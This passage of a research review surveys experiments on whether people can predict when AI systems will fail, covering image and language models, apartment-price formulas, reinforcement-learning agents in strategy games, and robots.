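The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI without any teaching. People also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. But the full lessons raised accuracy by only 2.2 points more than practice without descriptions, which is within the margin of error, so the descriptions may have added less than the practice did. On-screen advice did not further help people who had had the lessons.

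All the participants, including those without lessons, had seen a card that listed the AI's accuracy on different kinds of pictures. The AI was right on 90% of scenes with more than five traffic lights, but on only 62% of scenes with one to four. This information is accurate but would be hard for a driver to use, because someone who can't tell whether a blurred scene contains a traffic light can't tell how many it contains. A useful description of a weak spot has to refer to something people can recognise before they know the answer.

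The lessons had no effect in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. People scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% after them. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations often contained signs of uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful. The participants also scored only 52.8% on their own, compared with 72.9% for the model. Like the people judging hotel reviews, they often had no better answer when they doubted the AI's.

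### Understanding the model and still missing its mistakes

Instead of listing a model's weak spots, one could show people exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula's predictions. The formula added or subtracted a fixed amount for each feature, and only some participants could see it. One version used two features and another used eight, but both gave the same predictions in nearly every case.

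For each apartment in the main experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its output. But on ordinary apartments, where the model was usually more accurate than they were, they were no more likely to follow it than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

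One case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, more than $1 million in total, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. People busy with the numbers in the formula may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual. Two later experiments support that explanation. When participants estimated the prices before seeing the model, those with the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

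The note told people where to be careful without explaining the formula. Without it, they had to notice the strange layout, work out what the formula would predict, and compare that with what the apartment might really be worth. Telling them that the model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms would have spared them most of these steps. The experiment also shows that action prediction differs from failure prediction, because the people who were best at predicting the model's output were among the worst at correcting its biggest error.

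However, the finding depends heavily on one artificial apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people stayed about equally close to the model's prediction whether or not they saw the formula. The formula was also far simpler than an image or language model, whose workings nobody can show in full on a screen.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The models in these experiments are old, and a list of Vicki's quirks would be little help to someone using a current system. In informal trials, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people's skill at predicting one visual question-answering model carried over to another, but those models came from the same period and may have had similar faults.

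As models improve, their weak spots could also become harder to describe. Before the 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues examined one of the best real models for answering the Wikipedia questions and found only a few small regions of error, which is one reason they used a simulated AI. As with Marvin, people can learn where a model fails only if its errors follow a reasonably simple pattern.

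Earlier attempts to teach people a language model's failure patterns had not stopped them from relying on it too much. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests one possible explanation, that no such patterns existed. The researchers grouped the questions in two datasets by their labels and found groups that were large enough to be worth teaching and on which the model often failed. They conclude that teaching people successfully depends on better automatic methods for finding such groups.

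Most onboarding experiments measure the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, which depends on whether people can correct an error as well as on whether they expect it. The 2025 experiment also measured whether people could predict, from the patterns they had learned, where the model was likely to fail. Teaching improved these predictions but not joint accuracy. That agrees with the results for hotel reviews and exam questions, where people who had reason to doubt the AI often could not do better themselves. The 2025 result also means that the earlier experiments may have underestimated how much people learned about the AI's failures.

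*Engaging with AI* (2025) also found a difference between explaining an answer and warning of an error. Participants found the AI's detailed reasoning helpful, but it didn't immediately change how much they relied on the AI. Seeing the AI's confidence led them to follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Vicki's confidence bars had not helped in this way, probably because they predicted its errors poorly. Questions from the AI also helped participants rely on it more appropriately, although they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

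Anthis and colleagues found a similar gap between expectations and behaviour in their diagram-drawing experiment. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams affected how well people expected it to perform, but hardly changed their bids. The researchers propose a follow-up that tells some people the pattern of failures outright, to test whether participants failed to act on it because it wasn't clear enough.

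## Guessing a general-purpose model's abilities from a few answers

Vicki only answered questions about pictures, and Marvin only inspected objects on an assembly line. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts any typed request, including many that its developers never tested. Nobody can give users a complete list of its weaknesses, so users extrapolate from the few results they have seen. Someone who has watched a chatbot correct the grammar in an essay has to guess whether it can also plan a trip.

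People's guesses about what a chatbot can do affect how well it performs in use, because they mostly ask it questions they think it can answer. A classifier on an assembly line, by contrast, receives objects whether or not it can handle them.

### How one answer changes expectations about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of extrapolation in an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

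The researchers write b(x | f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f), which they call the human generalization function. The change in belief is

Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose someone gives the model a 60% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then lowers the estimate to 45% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong. The change is −15 percentage points.

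The survey drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed no beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and showed later participants mainly those pairs. The resulting 18,972 examples are useful for studying how people generalize, but belief changes are much more common in them than they would be with randomly paired questions.

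People's reactions were predictable enough that BERT, given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simpler program that used only whether the model's answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a right answer to an easy question about colour should hardly affect people's expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer should lower them.

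### Why a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. The other is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, but may conclude from the second model's success at multivariable calculus that it can do any mathematics.

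If the user has 30 questions of each kind, the first model gets 30 out of 30 right, while the second gets 60 out of 90. The second model is no worse on any question, yet its accuracy in use is 67% instead of 100%. It also gives 30 more correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much a mistake costs. Under the payoffs in the assembly-line game, where a correct answer earned 4 cents and a mistake cost 16, the first model would earn $1.20 and the second would lose $2.40. If a mistake costs less than a correct answer earns, the second model is the better choice.

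He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions that depend on personal preference, such as how much risk to take. In their mathematical model, users who underestimate how far an AI's choices differ from people's may delegate too many decisions. Bringing the AI's choices closer to what people want can leave these users worse off, because they then delegate decisions they should have kept.

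To see whether real models mislead people in this way, Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them on 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs. They scored each belief b by

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers count. A weight of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever its chance of being right seems better than even, and a weight of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Four of the models show the pattern:

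| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best at the 50% and 90% levels and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. In one case, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

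The reversal is small, however. At the 99% level, almost all of the score comes from questions that the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance on those questions and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%. So people were overconfident in both models on these questions, and only slightly more so in GPT-4. The score also doesn't apply the user's threshold. Someone who insisted on 99% confidence would rarely use a model they gave a 62% chance.

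All eight models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the ranking is out of date. But the problem could persist as models improve. A stronger model is more likely to get the observed question right, which raises people's confidence about related questions, including the few it will get wrong.

### Expecting one general ability

The trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues shows what people expect after seeing many answers instead of one. In January 2023, its 203 participants also answered the questions themselves. There were four sets of 12 questions on each of four topics: art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Participants estimated their own scores and those of the AI or other person. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so that differences in the estimates would reflect beliefs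 about AI.

A third of the participants never saw the true scores. On average, they thought an AI had answered 3.0 more questions per set correctly than they themselves had, but that another person had answered only 0.8 more. Feedback narrowed the gap, but after 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 of a question higher than an equally accurate person.

Participants also kept assuming that the AI's ability in one topic indicated its ability in the others. Those assigned a weak AI lowered their estimates in all four topics after the first round, even though they had already been underestimating it in mathematics and video games. They did learn something about its strengths, because a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But their estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average.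 People who make this mistake will use an AI too little in its strongest topics and too much in its weakest.

Four sets per topic is little evidence, so some caution is sensible. But caution can't be the full explanation, because participants distinguished more sharply between topics when judging a person. The researchers could also choose a different language model for each topic, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be equally wrong about a single model.

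People also carry expectations over between very different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task and saw the correct answer every time. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

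The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because a system that does one job well may be more likely to do others well. In this experiment, though, the carry-over misled people, and they were slow to correct it. The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that probability theory prescribes:

(result − previous belief) / (n₀ + t)

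The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ expresses how firmly the person held the original belief, as an equivalent number of earlier observations. Suppose someone starts at 70% with n₀ = 4 and then sees an error. Their belief should fall by 0.7/(4 + 1), or 14 percentage points. Participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as they should have.

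This carry-over is compatible with the finding that most single answers don't change people's predictions. Survey participants saw only one answer, often to an unrelated question, whereas these participants had watched the same assistant succeed or fail ten times.

### Using human difficulty as a guide

When people have little evidence about an AI, they may judge how hard a task is for it by how hard the task would be for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on those problems. For each 10-point rise in a problem's human failure rate, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points for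 a person's. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

Kelly and colleagues also found that people relied less on their own sense of difficulty when predicting how an AI would do than when predicting how other people would do. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions lowered their estimates of other people's performance but hardly changed their estimates of an AI's.

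In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People's advantage on easy problems was small enough to miss in 60 rounds, so some of these mistakes may have been bad luck, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two presentations.

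Errors that look foolish can also put people off a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very helpful. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, less reasonably, a recommendation for baby food. Among parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

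This seems to conflict with the diagram-drawing experiment by Anthis and colleagues in 2026, where errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. One likely reason is that participants in the diagram experiment had more evidence. They saw all the attempts in rough order of difficulty, followed by a summary, while people in the mathematics experiment revised their beliefs after a single result.

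Familiarity with AI may also matter. After seeing five errors on easy diagrams, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than those who did so at least weekly. They also bid less than similar people who had seen five errors on hard diagrams. Both findings come from an exploratory analysis by Anthis and colleagues, so they need to be tested again.

How hard people find a task can help predict how well a model will do on it. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of text task and language. Human performance had a rank correlation of 0.47 with that of GPT-5, the newest model tested, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order of difficulty. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments, models did better on the questions that human experts judged easier.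 People who expect an AI to struggle with the same tasks they do will therefore be right fairly often, but they will sometimes be wrong.

### From chatbots to robots

The owner of a robot that takes free-form instructions faces the same problem, and there is some direct evidence of how people extrapolate. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied 32 people, using a real robot that did household tasks and a simulated self-driving car. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to succeed at three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated the three tasks again.

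Trust spread mainly to similar tasks. In the household experiment, participants' trust in the robot on the task they had watched differed by only 0.28 points from their trust in it on another task of the same type, such as picking up a different object. The difference was 1.78 points for a task of another type, such as moving around a room. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because it had just handled a bottle of a similar shape. Success on a hard task also made people trust the robot with easier ones, but success on an easy task increased their trust much less for harder ones.

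So people judge robots by the similarity and difficulty of tasks, much as they judge chatbots. The researchers could not check whether those judgements were accurate, because they had programmed every success and failure in advance. The robot therefore had no real success rate on the other tasks to compare with the participants' trust.

People will probably make mistakes when predicting learned policies, such as those that still went for the soup when the instruction named the tomato sauce. Instructions also leave many choices open, and He and colleagues found that people expect an AI to choose much as they would. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better. The experiment covered GPT-4o's economic decisions, not physical actions.

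The later steps of the argument lack direct evidence. The experiments with language models don't show whether owners would give a more capable robot so many unsuitable jobs that it did worse than a simpler one, or how quickly owners would correct their expectations. A dropped can is easier to notice than a wrong answer in a paragraph of text, which should help owners learn faster, but each attempt takes longer to watch. People who believe AI outperforms humans at trivia may not believe the same about housework. If owners do judge how hard a job is for a robot by how hard it is for a person, they will be least prepared for failures at jobs almost any adult can do, such as picking up a cup.

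## Predicting a reinforcement-learning agent in a strategy game

A game-playing agent makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has little effect on the next request. Many of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards and gradually learn which actions earn the most. They may give up points now to earn more later, so a sensible move can look like a mistake to someone watching.

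In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well non-experts could predict the behavior of a reinforcement-learning agent in a strategy game, and whether explanations helped. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants (78%) had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games, in which players command units and buildings in a continuous battle.

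The researchers built a much simpler game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map, with one object in each of the four quadrants, and had to attack one of them. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. After destroying something, it moved to a new map but kept its health, so damage from one fight left it weaker for the next.

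Participants watched the agent make 14 decisions. Before each one, they clicked on the object they expected it to attack and wrote down why, but they did not predict whether the agent would fail. They then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars and a fourth saw both, with about 31 people in each. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

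### How the agent values a move

The agent's value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The agent attacks whichever target has the highest value.

A single number for each target shows which one the agent will attack but not why. Anderson and colleagues therefore used reward decomposition, which splits the value by type of reward. They had six types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate neural network estimated the future reward of each type c, and the agent added up the estimates:

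Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the agent predicts that attacking one fort will gain 150 points from enemy losses but lose 40 from damage to friendly forts, for a total of 110. It predicts that attacking another fort will gain 120 points and lose 5, for a total of 115. It will attack the second fort, even though it predicts more damage to the enemy from attacking the first. Reward bars show these separate amounts for every target, so a viewer can see the trade-off.

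The agent learned the values by playing 30,000 games. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same experiment, give the rule that updated each estimate after a move:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, was 0.9. If the old estimate is 50, the reward is 21 and the estimate for the next action is 60, the agent computes a target of 21 + 0.9 × 60 = 75 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, to 52.5.

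Saliency maps show which parts of the game each value depends on. To make them, the researchers changed one object at a time and recalculated the value. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a big fort small, swapped a fort for a city, or altered an object's health by 30%. Each feature had its own map, where an object appeared brighter the more the value changed. For example, if turning an enemy fort into a friendly one cuts a value from 90 to 10, the fort appears bright on the friend-or-enemy map. The maps show only the size of the change, not its direction, so they can show that health matters but not whether the agent favours strong or weak targets.

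### Better descriptions without better predictions

The researchers marked people's descriptions of the agent against four ideas, each worth 25 points: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = .005). Judging by the published statistics, the gap was about 23 points, although scores varied widely within each group. Reward bars accounted for more of the improvement than saliency maps did, but people who saw the bars also found the explanations more mentally demanding.

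Predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions, and no explanation was best overall. Accuracy depended much more on the decision:

| Decision points | What the agent did | How well people predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | Made choices that most people expected | At least 75% were right without any explanation |
| 4 | Ignored an enemy tank that threatened a friend, and attacked another enemy | 77% were wrong |
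| 6, 9 and 11 | Attacked the weakest enemy at point 6 | People with no explanation did best, and people with both did worst |
| 10 and 12 | Attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than 25% |

Random guessing among the four possible targets would be right 25% of the time. That baseline is easy to beat, because anyone who knows that the agent avoids attacking friends can often rule out some of the targets. At points 3 and 5, the map had only one enemy, so high accuracy there mostly shows that people knew which side the agent was on.

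At point 10, all 32 people who had seen only reward bars were wrong. The chance of that under random guessing is about one in 10,000. They evidently shared a mistaken expectation, perhaps that the agent would finish off the weakest fort. An operator with such an expectation will be watching the wrong target, and may be worse off than one who knows they are guessing.

Anderson and colleagues think that people with both explanations did worst at points 6, 9 and 11 because they had too much information. The ranking is weak evidence, since with four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. Stronger evidence is that people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. They also had four times as many rows of saliency maps to study as the group that saw only maps, so the experiment doesn't show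 how well a more compact combination would have worked.

Reward bars helped most where they revealed a simple habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, possibly because none of its six reward types covered tanks. At points 3, 4 and 7, where enemy tanks appeared, both groups with reward bars predicted the agent's choices better than both groups without them. But most people still expected the agent to attack the tank at point 4.

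The reward bars also revealed a flaw that was nearly impossible to see from the agent's behaviour. The agent often predicted heavy losses from damage to its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. This happened because it had sometimes chosen targets at random during training to try new moves, and some of those attacks hit friends. The resulting losses became part of its estimates, which remained too pessimistic after training, when the random choices had stopped. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. Noticing it would not necessarily have helped them predict a failure, because the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another option.

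### Why a good description may not predict the next move

Most of the statements that earned marks in a description were too general to identify a target. Someone who wrote that the agent behaves consistently, maximises its score and attacks enemies would have earned 75 points without distinguishing one enemy fort from another.

The remaining idea, that the agent prefers large and healthy targets, was generally true but had exceptions. At point 6, a participant who had seen both explanations noted that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and predicted the wrong target. Another participant, who had seen no explanation, correctly predicted that it would attack the enemy with the least health. Only the first participant's rule would have earned marks in the final description.

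Someone who knows only roughly how the agent weighs its rewards can't reliably predict a close decision. With the two forts worth 110 and 115 points, a 10-point error in estimating either one could easily put them in the wrong order. Rough knowledge is more useful in a critical state, where the options differ much more in value.

The order of events also made prediction harder. Participants saw the explanation only after the agent had moved, and then had to apply it to a different map. If they had seen the reward bars before predicting, they could have added them up to find the answer. Instead, many people who were shown reward bars tried to imagine what the next set would look like. The group that saw only reward bars also referred less often to what was on the map, which may have made them miss some of the easier predictions.

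Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, found the same split between understanding and prediction in a different game. Their 69 participants, also without AI training, watched two agents play a modified version of tic-tac-toe and predicted one agent's moves. About half saw the original explanations, and the rest saw a version redesigned for people who solve problems in different ways. The redesign significantly improved participants' mental models but not their predictions. The researchers later found that the amount of random noise in the agent had differed between games, which could have made its moves harder to predict, although its developer thought the effect was small.

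*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) had a more encouraging result. About 120 people watched an agent play StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players build an economy and an army. Those who received explanations based on a causal model of the agent's actions predicted what it would do significantly better than the comparison groups. Anderson and colleagues point out that these participants chose from a short list of actions, whereas people in their own experiment could choose any action open to the agent. But the agent had only four possible targets in that experiment, so this difference seems unlikely to explain much. The type of explanation may matter more, because people can apply a statement about cause and effect to a new situation more easily than a set of numbers. The StarCraft II study also excluded people who rushed or gave answers of only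 a word or two, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than most.

Causal explanations can also be too obvious to help. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, argue that in games with many units, the older method may reveal little more than that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. Their own method looks for causal links between broader features, such as how many units of each type each side has. In a small study that the researchers describe as exploratory, experts found this useful for examining an agent's strategy.

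Another possibility is that the agent made the task difficult. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people may struggle to form a coherent mental model of an agent that has no coherent model of its own. The agent in the four-target game had values for its actions but made no explicit forecast of what would happen next. The researchers therefore built an agent for a StarCraft II game that plans by predicting how both sides might move. They compared 11 people who could see this plan with 11 who saw an explanation without the forecasts. The first group made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the second made 20. This suggests that people found the plan easier to use, but the number of comments doesn't measure how well they could predict the agent.

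### Steering round a planted failure

A supervisor needs to know when an agent is likely to fail, but can often manage without knowing its next move. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, studied failure prediction more directly for the explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In their version of StarCraft II, players defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies. They could control both groups themselves or hand one to an AI agent. Each surviving marine was worth 20 points, so players who handed over a group relied on the agent for up to 100 points.

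The researchers deliberately made the agent fail in about a third of the waves. It stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

The participants, who had 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II, first played alone and then with the agent. They then studied explanations of its recorded decisions and played with it again. The explanations showed which features of the situation had led to each action, such as the marines' health or the number of enemies in part of the map. Afterwards, they had better mental models of the agent, chose better when to use it, and scored more points. They also found ways to prevent its failures. Those who understood the example condition could use their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter, and the researchers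 often saw players do this.

Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, these players could act on what they had learned, by taking over the agent's marines or changing the situation when they expected it to fail. The article does not state how many people took part, or give the size of the improvement in its text. The explanations also came after the other rounds, so practice may have contributed, although the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

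An experimenter led each participant through the display, and participants read explanations aloud and discussed their meaning before exploring on their own. Druce and colleagues introduced this procedure because wrong mental models were so persistent. Some people saw a few failures and dismissed the agent as terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. People also sometimes credited the agent with elaborate tactics when it was doing something as simple as attacking the nearest enemy.

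In an earlier study by the same team, 22 people used explanations of software that identified pedestrians. Charles River Analytics, the company that led the work, reports that the explanations increased people's trust in the software and acceptance of it, but did not help them predict what it would do. Greater trust without better predictions could make people less ready for a failure, so researchers need to test predictions separately from people's opinions of a system.

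### Finding faults in a decision that has already happened

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether a structured review could help people find errors in an agent's reasoning. They adapted the after-action review, a method the US Army developed for training soldiers by discussing what happened in an exercise. People using their version first say what should happen at a decision point, then watch the agent act, describe what it did, suggest why, and record what they would change. After several decisions, they draw more general lessons.

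The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but no training in AI. They watched the planning agent lose a game of StarCraft II and examined two of its decisions in detail. Diagrams showed several moves the agent had considered, what it expected to happen after each, and its estimated chance of winning. The researchers knew of ten faults in these diagrams, five for each decision. In one, the agent expected a building to produce two units of a certain type in one round, when it can produce only one. In another, the agent's estimate of who would win was apparently reversed.

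Everyone saw the same diagrams. The review group also had to answer questions about what had happened, why, and what should change. They had to finish checking each row before moving on, and they could label the problems they found.

| | With the review | Without the review |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
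| Average precision of the reports | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Precision here is roughly the share of reports that matched one of the ten faults. If the review group had filed twice as many reports of the same quality, they would have found about 17% of the faults. They did better than that because their reports were also more accurate. But they spent significantly more time on the task, which may account for some of the benefit.

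Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had already trimmed the diagrams to parts with known problems. They had two hours for the whole session, including a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. Their precision was low partly because the instructions told them to report anything they considered a problem.

Khanna and colleagues distinguish a fault in the agent's reasoning from a failure, which is a visibly poor decision. A fault doesn't always produce a failure, because a mistaken forecast may not change which move looks best. The experiment therefore shows that people can find some faults when they inspect a decision closely, but not that they can predict when the agent will next play badly. Participants whose labels described general ideas, such as bad predictions or miscounted units, tended to find more faults than those who used labels like "problem2".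 Such labels might help people predict failures, but people who were already good at the task may simply have written better labels.

More recent work has extended this approach to other games. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a review tool for people who work with an AI teammate in Minecraft, a building and survival game. The tool lets them replay the mission from each team member's viewpoint and ask a chatbot what the AI experienced. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 70 people tried to identify what had caused an agent to act unexpectedly. Of these, 37 received explanations. Both papers deal with events that have already happened, so they are more relevant to diagnosing failures than to predicting them.

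### Do natural faults follow rules?

The faults planted in the StarCraft II agent occurred under exact conditions, much like the errors with simple boundaries in the assembly-line game. They also caused an obvious change in the agent's behaviour, and the explanations pointed players towards those conditions.

Druce and colleagues had a very different experience with an agent they had trained to play Amidar, an old arcade game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed skilful, and often turned onto a side path just before an enemy reached it. The researchers expected to explain these turns as responses to the enemy. But when they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern and its score fell sharply. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar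 situations without learning any general rule.

An observer could learn that this agent fails in unfamiliar situations, but that would be hard to use to predict failures, because some of the changes that confused it also occur in normal play and a person can't easily tell which boards it has effectively memorised. How brittle an agent is also depends on its training. The researchers tested agents that balance a pole on a cart from a wider range of starting positions than the agents had trained on. Agents trained with one learning method succeeded in 92% of tests, and those trained with another succeeded in 82%.

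Other natural faults follow a pattern. The agent in the four-target game consistently undervalued enemy tanks, and it was too cautious about friendly fire because of a known feature of its training. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), reviewers found errors in a planning agent's forecasts and suspected that it had been trained on too few games with a certain unit in the bottom half of the map. An operator could use a pattern like that to predict failures, since the unit and its position are visible before anything goes wrong.

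Finding the rule is the hard part. Khanna and colleagues took their ten faults from the agent's natural errors, but had to exaggerate some of them because people in trial runs rarely noticed the originals. The researchers who planted faults in StarCraft II knew the answer in advance and could check that their explanations led people to it. With a natural fault, someone has to discover the pattern before anyone can teach it. The reviewers of the planning agent did this partly by hand, then wrote scripts to search for similar errors in its other decisions. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws* recommends using the results to decide which flaws engineers should fix first, but an operator could also use them to decide which situations to watch.

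## Teaching a robot's policy through selected demonstrations

Reviewers had to search through many of the planning agent's decisions to find errors in its forecasts, and people who watch a robot at work have a similar problem. Most of what a competent policy does is routine, so an hour of driving may contain only a few informative seconds. Researchers have therefore tried showing people a small set of selected examples before they start supervising. Some pick moments when the choice of action matters most. Others pick examples from which people can work out how the robot weighs its rewards and then predict what it will do somewhere new. Reward bars and saliency maps explain one decision at a time, whereas these examples should help people understand the whole policy.

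### Finding the moments that matter

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that a supervisor doesn't need to know what a robot would do in every situation. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether a car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to one side, but how it responds when the car in front brakes hard matters a great deal.

To find these critical states, the researchers use the policy's own estimates of future reward, the action values Q(s, a). A state is critical if

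max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and the average run over all the available actions, and t is a threshold that the researchers choose. The left side shows how much worse the policy expects to do by acting at random than by taking its best action.

Some policies give each action a probability instead of a value. For these, a state is critical if the entropy, a measure of how undecided the policy is, falls below a threshold:

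H = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s) < t

A policy that is equally likely to take any of four actions has an entropy of 2 bits. If it takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

The entropy rule works only if the policy acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success. They still found the action-value rule more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy.

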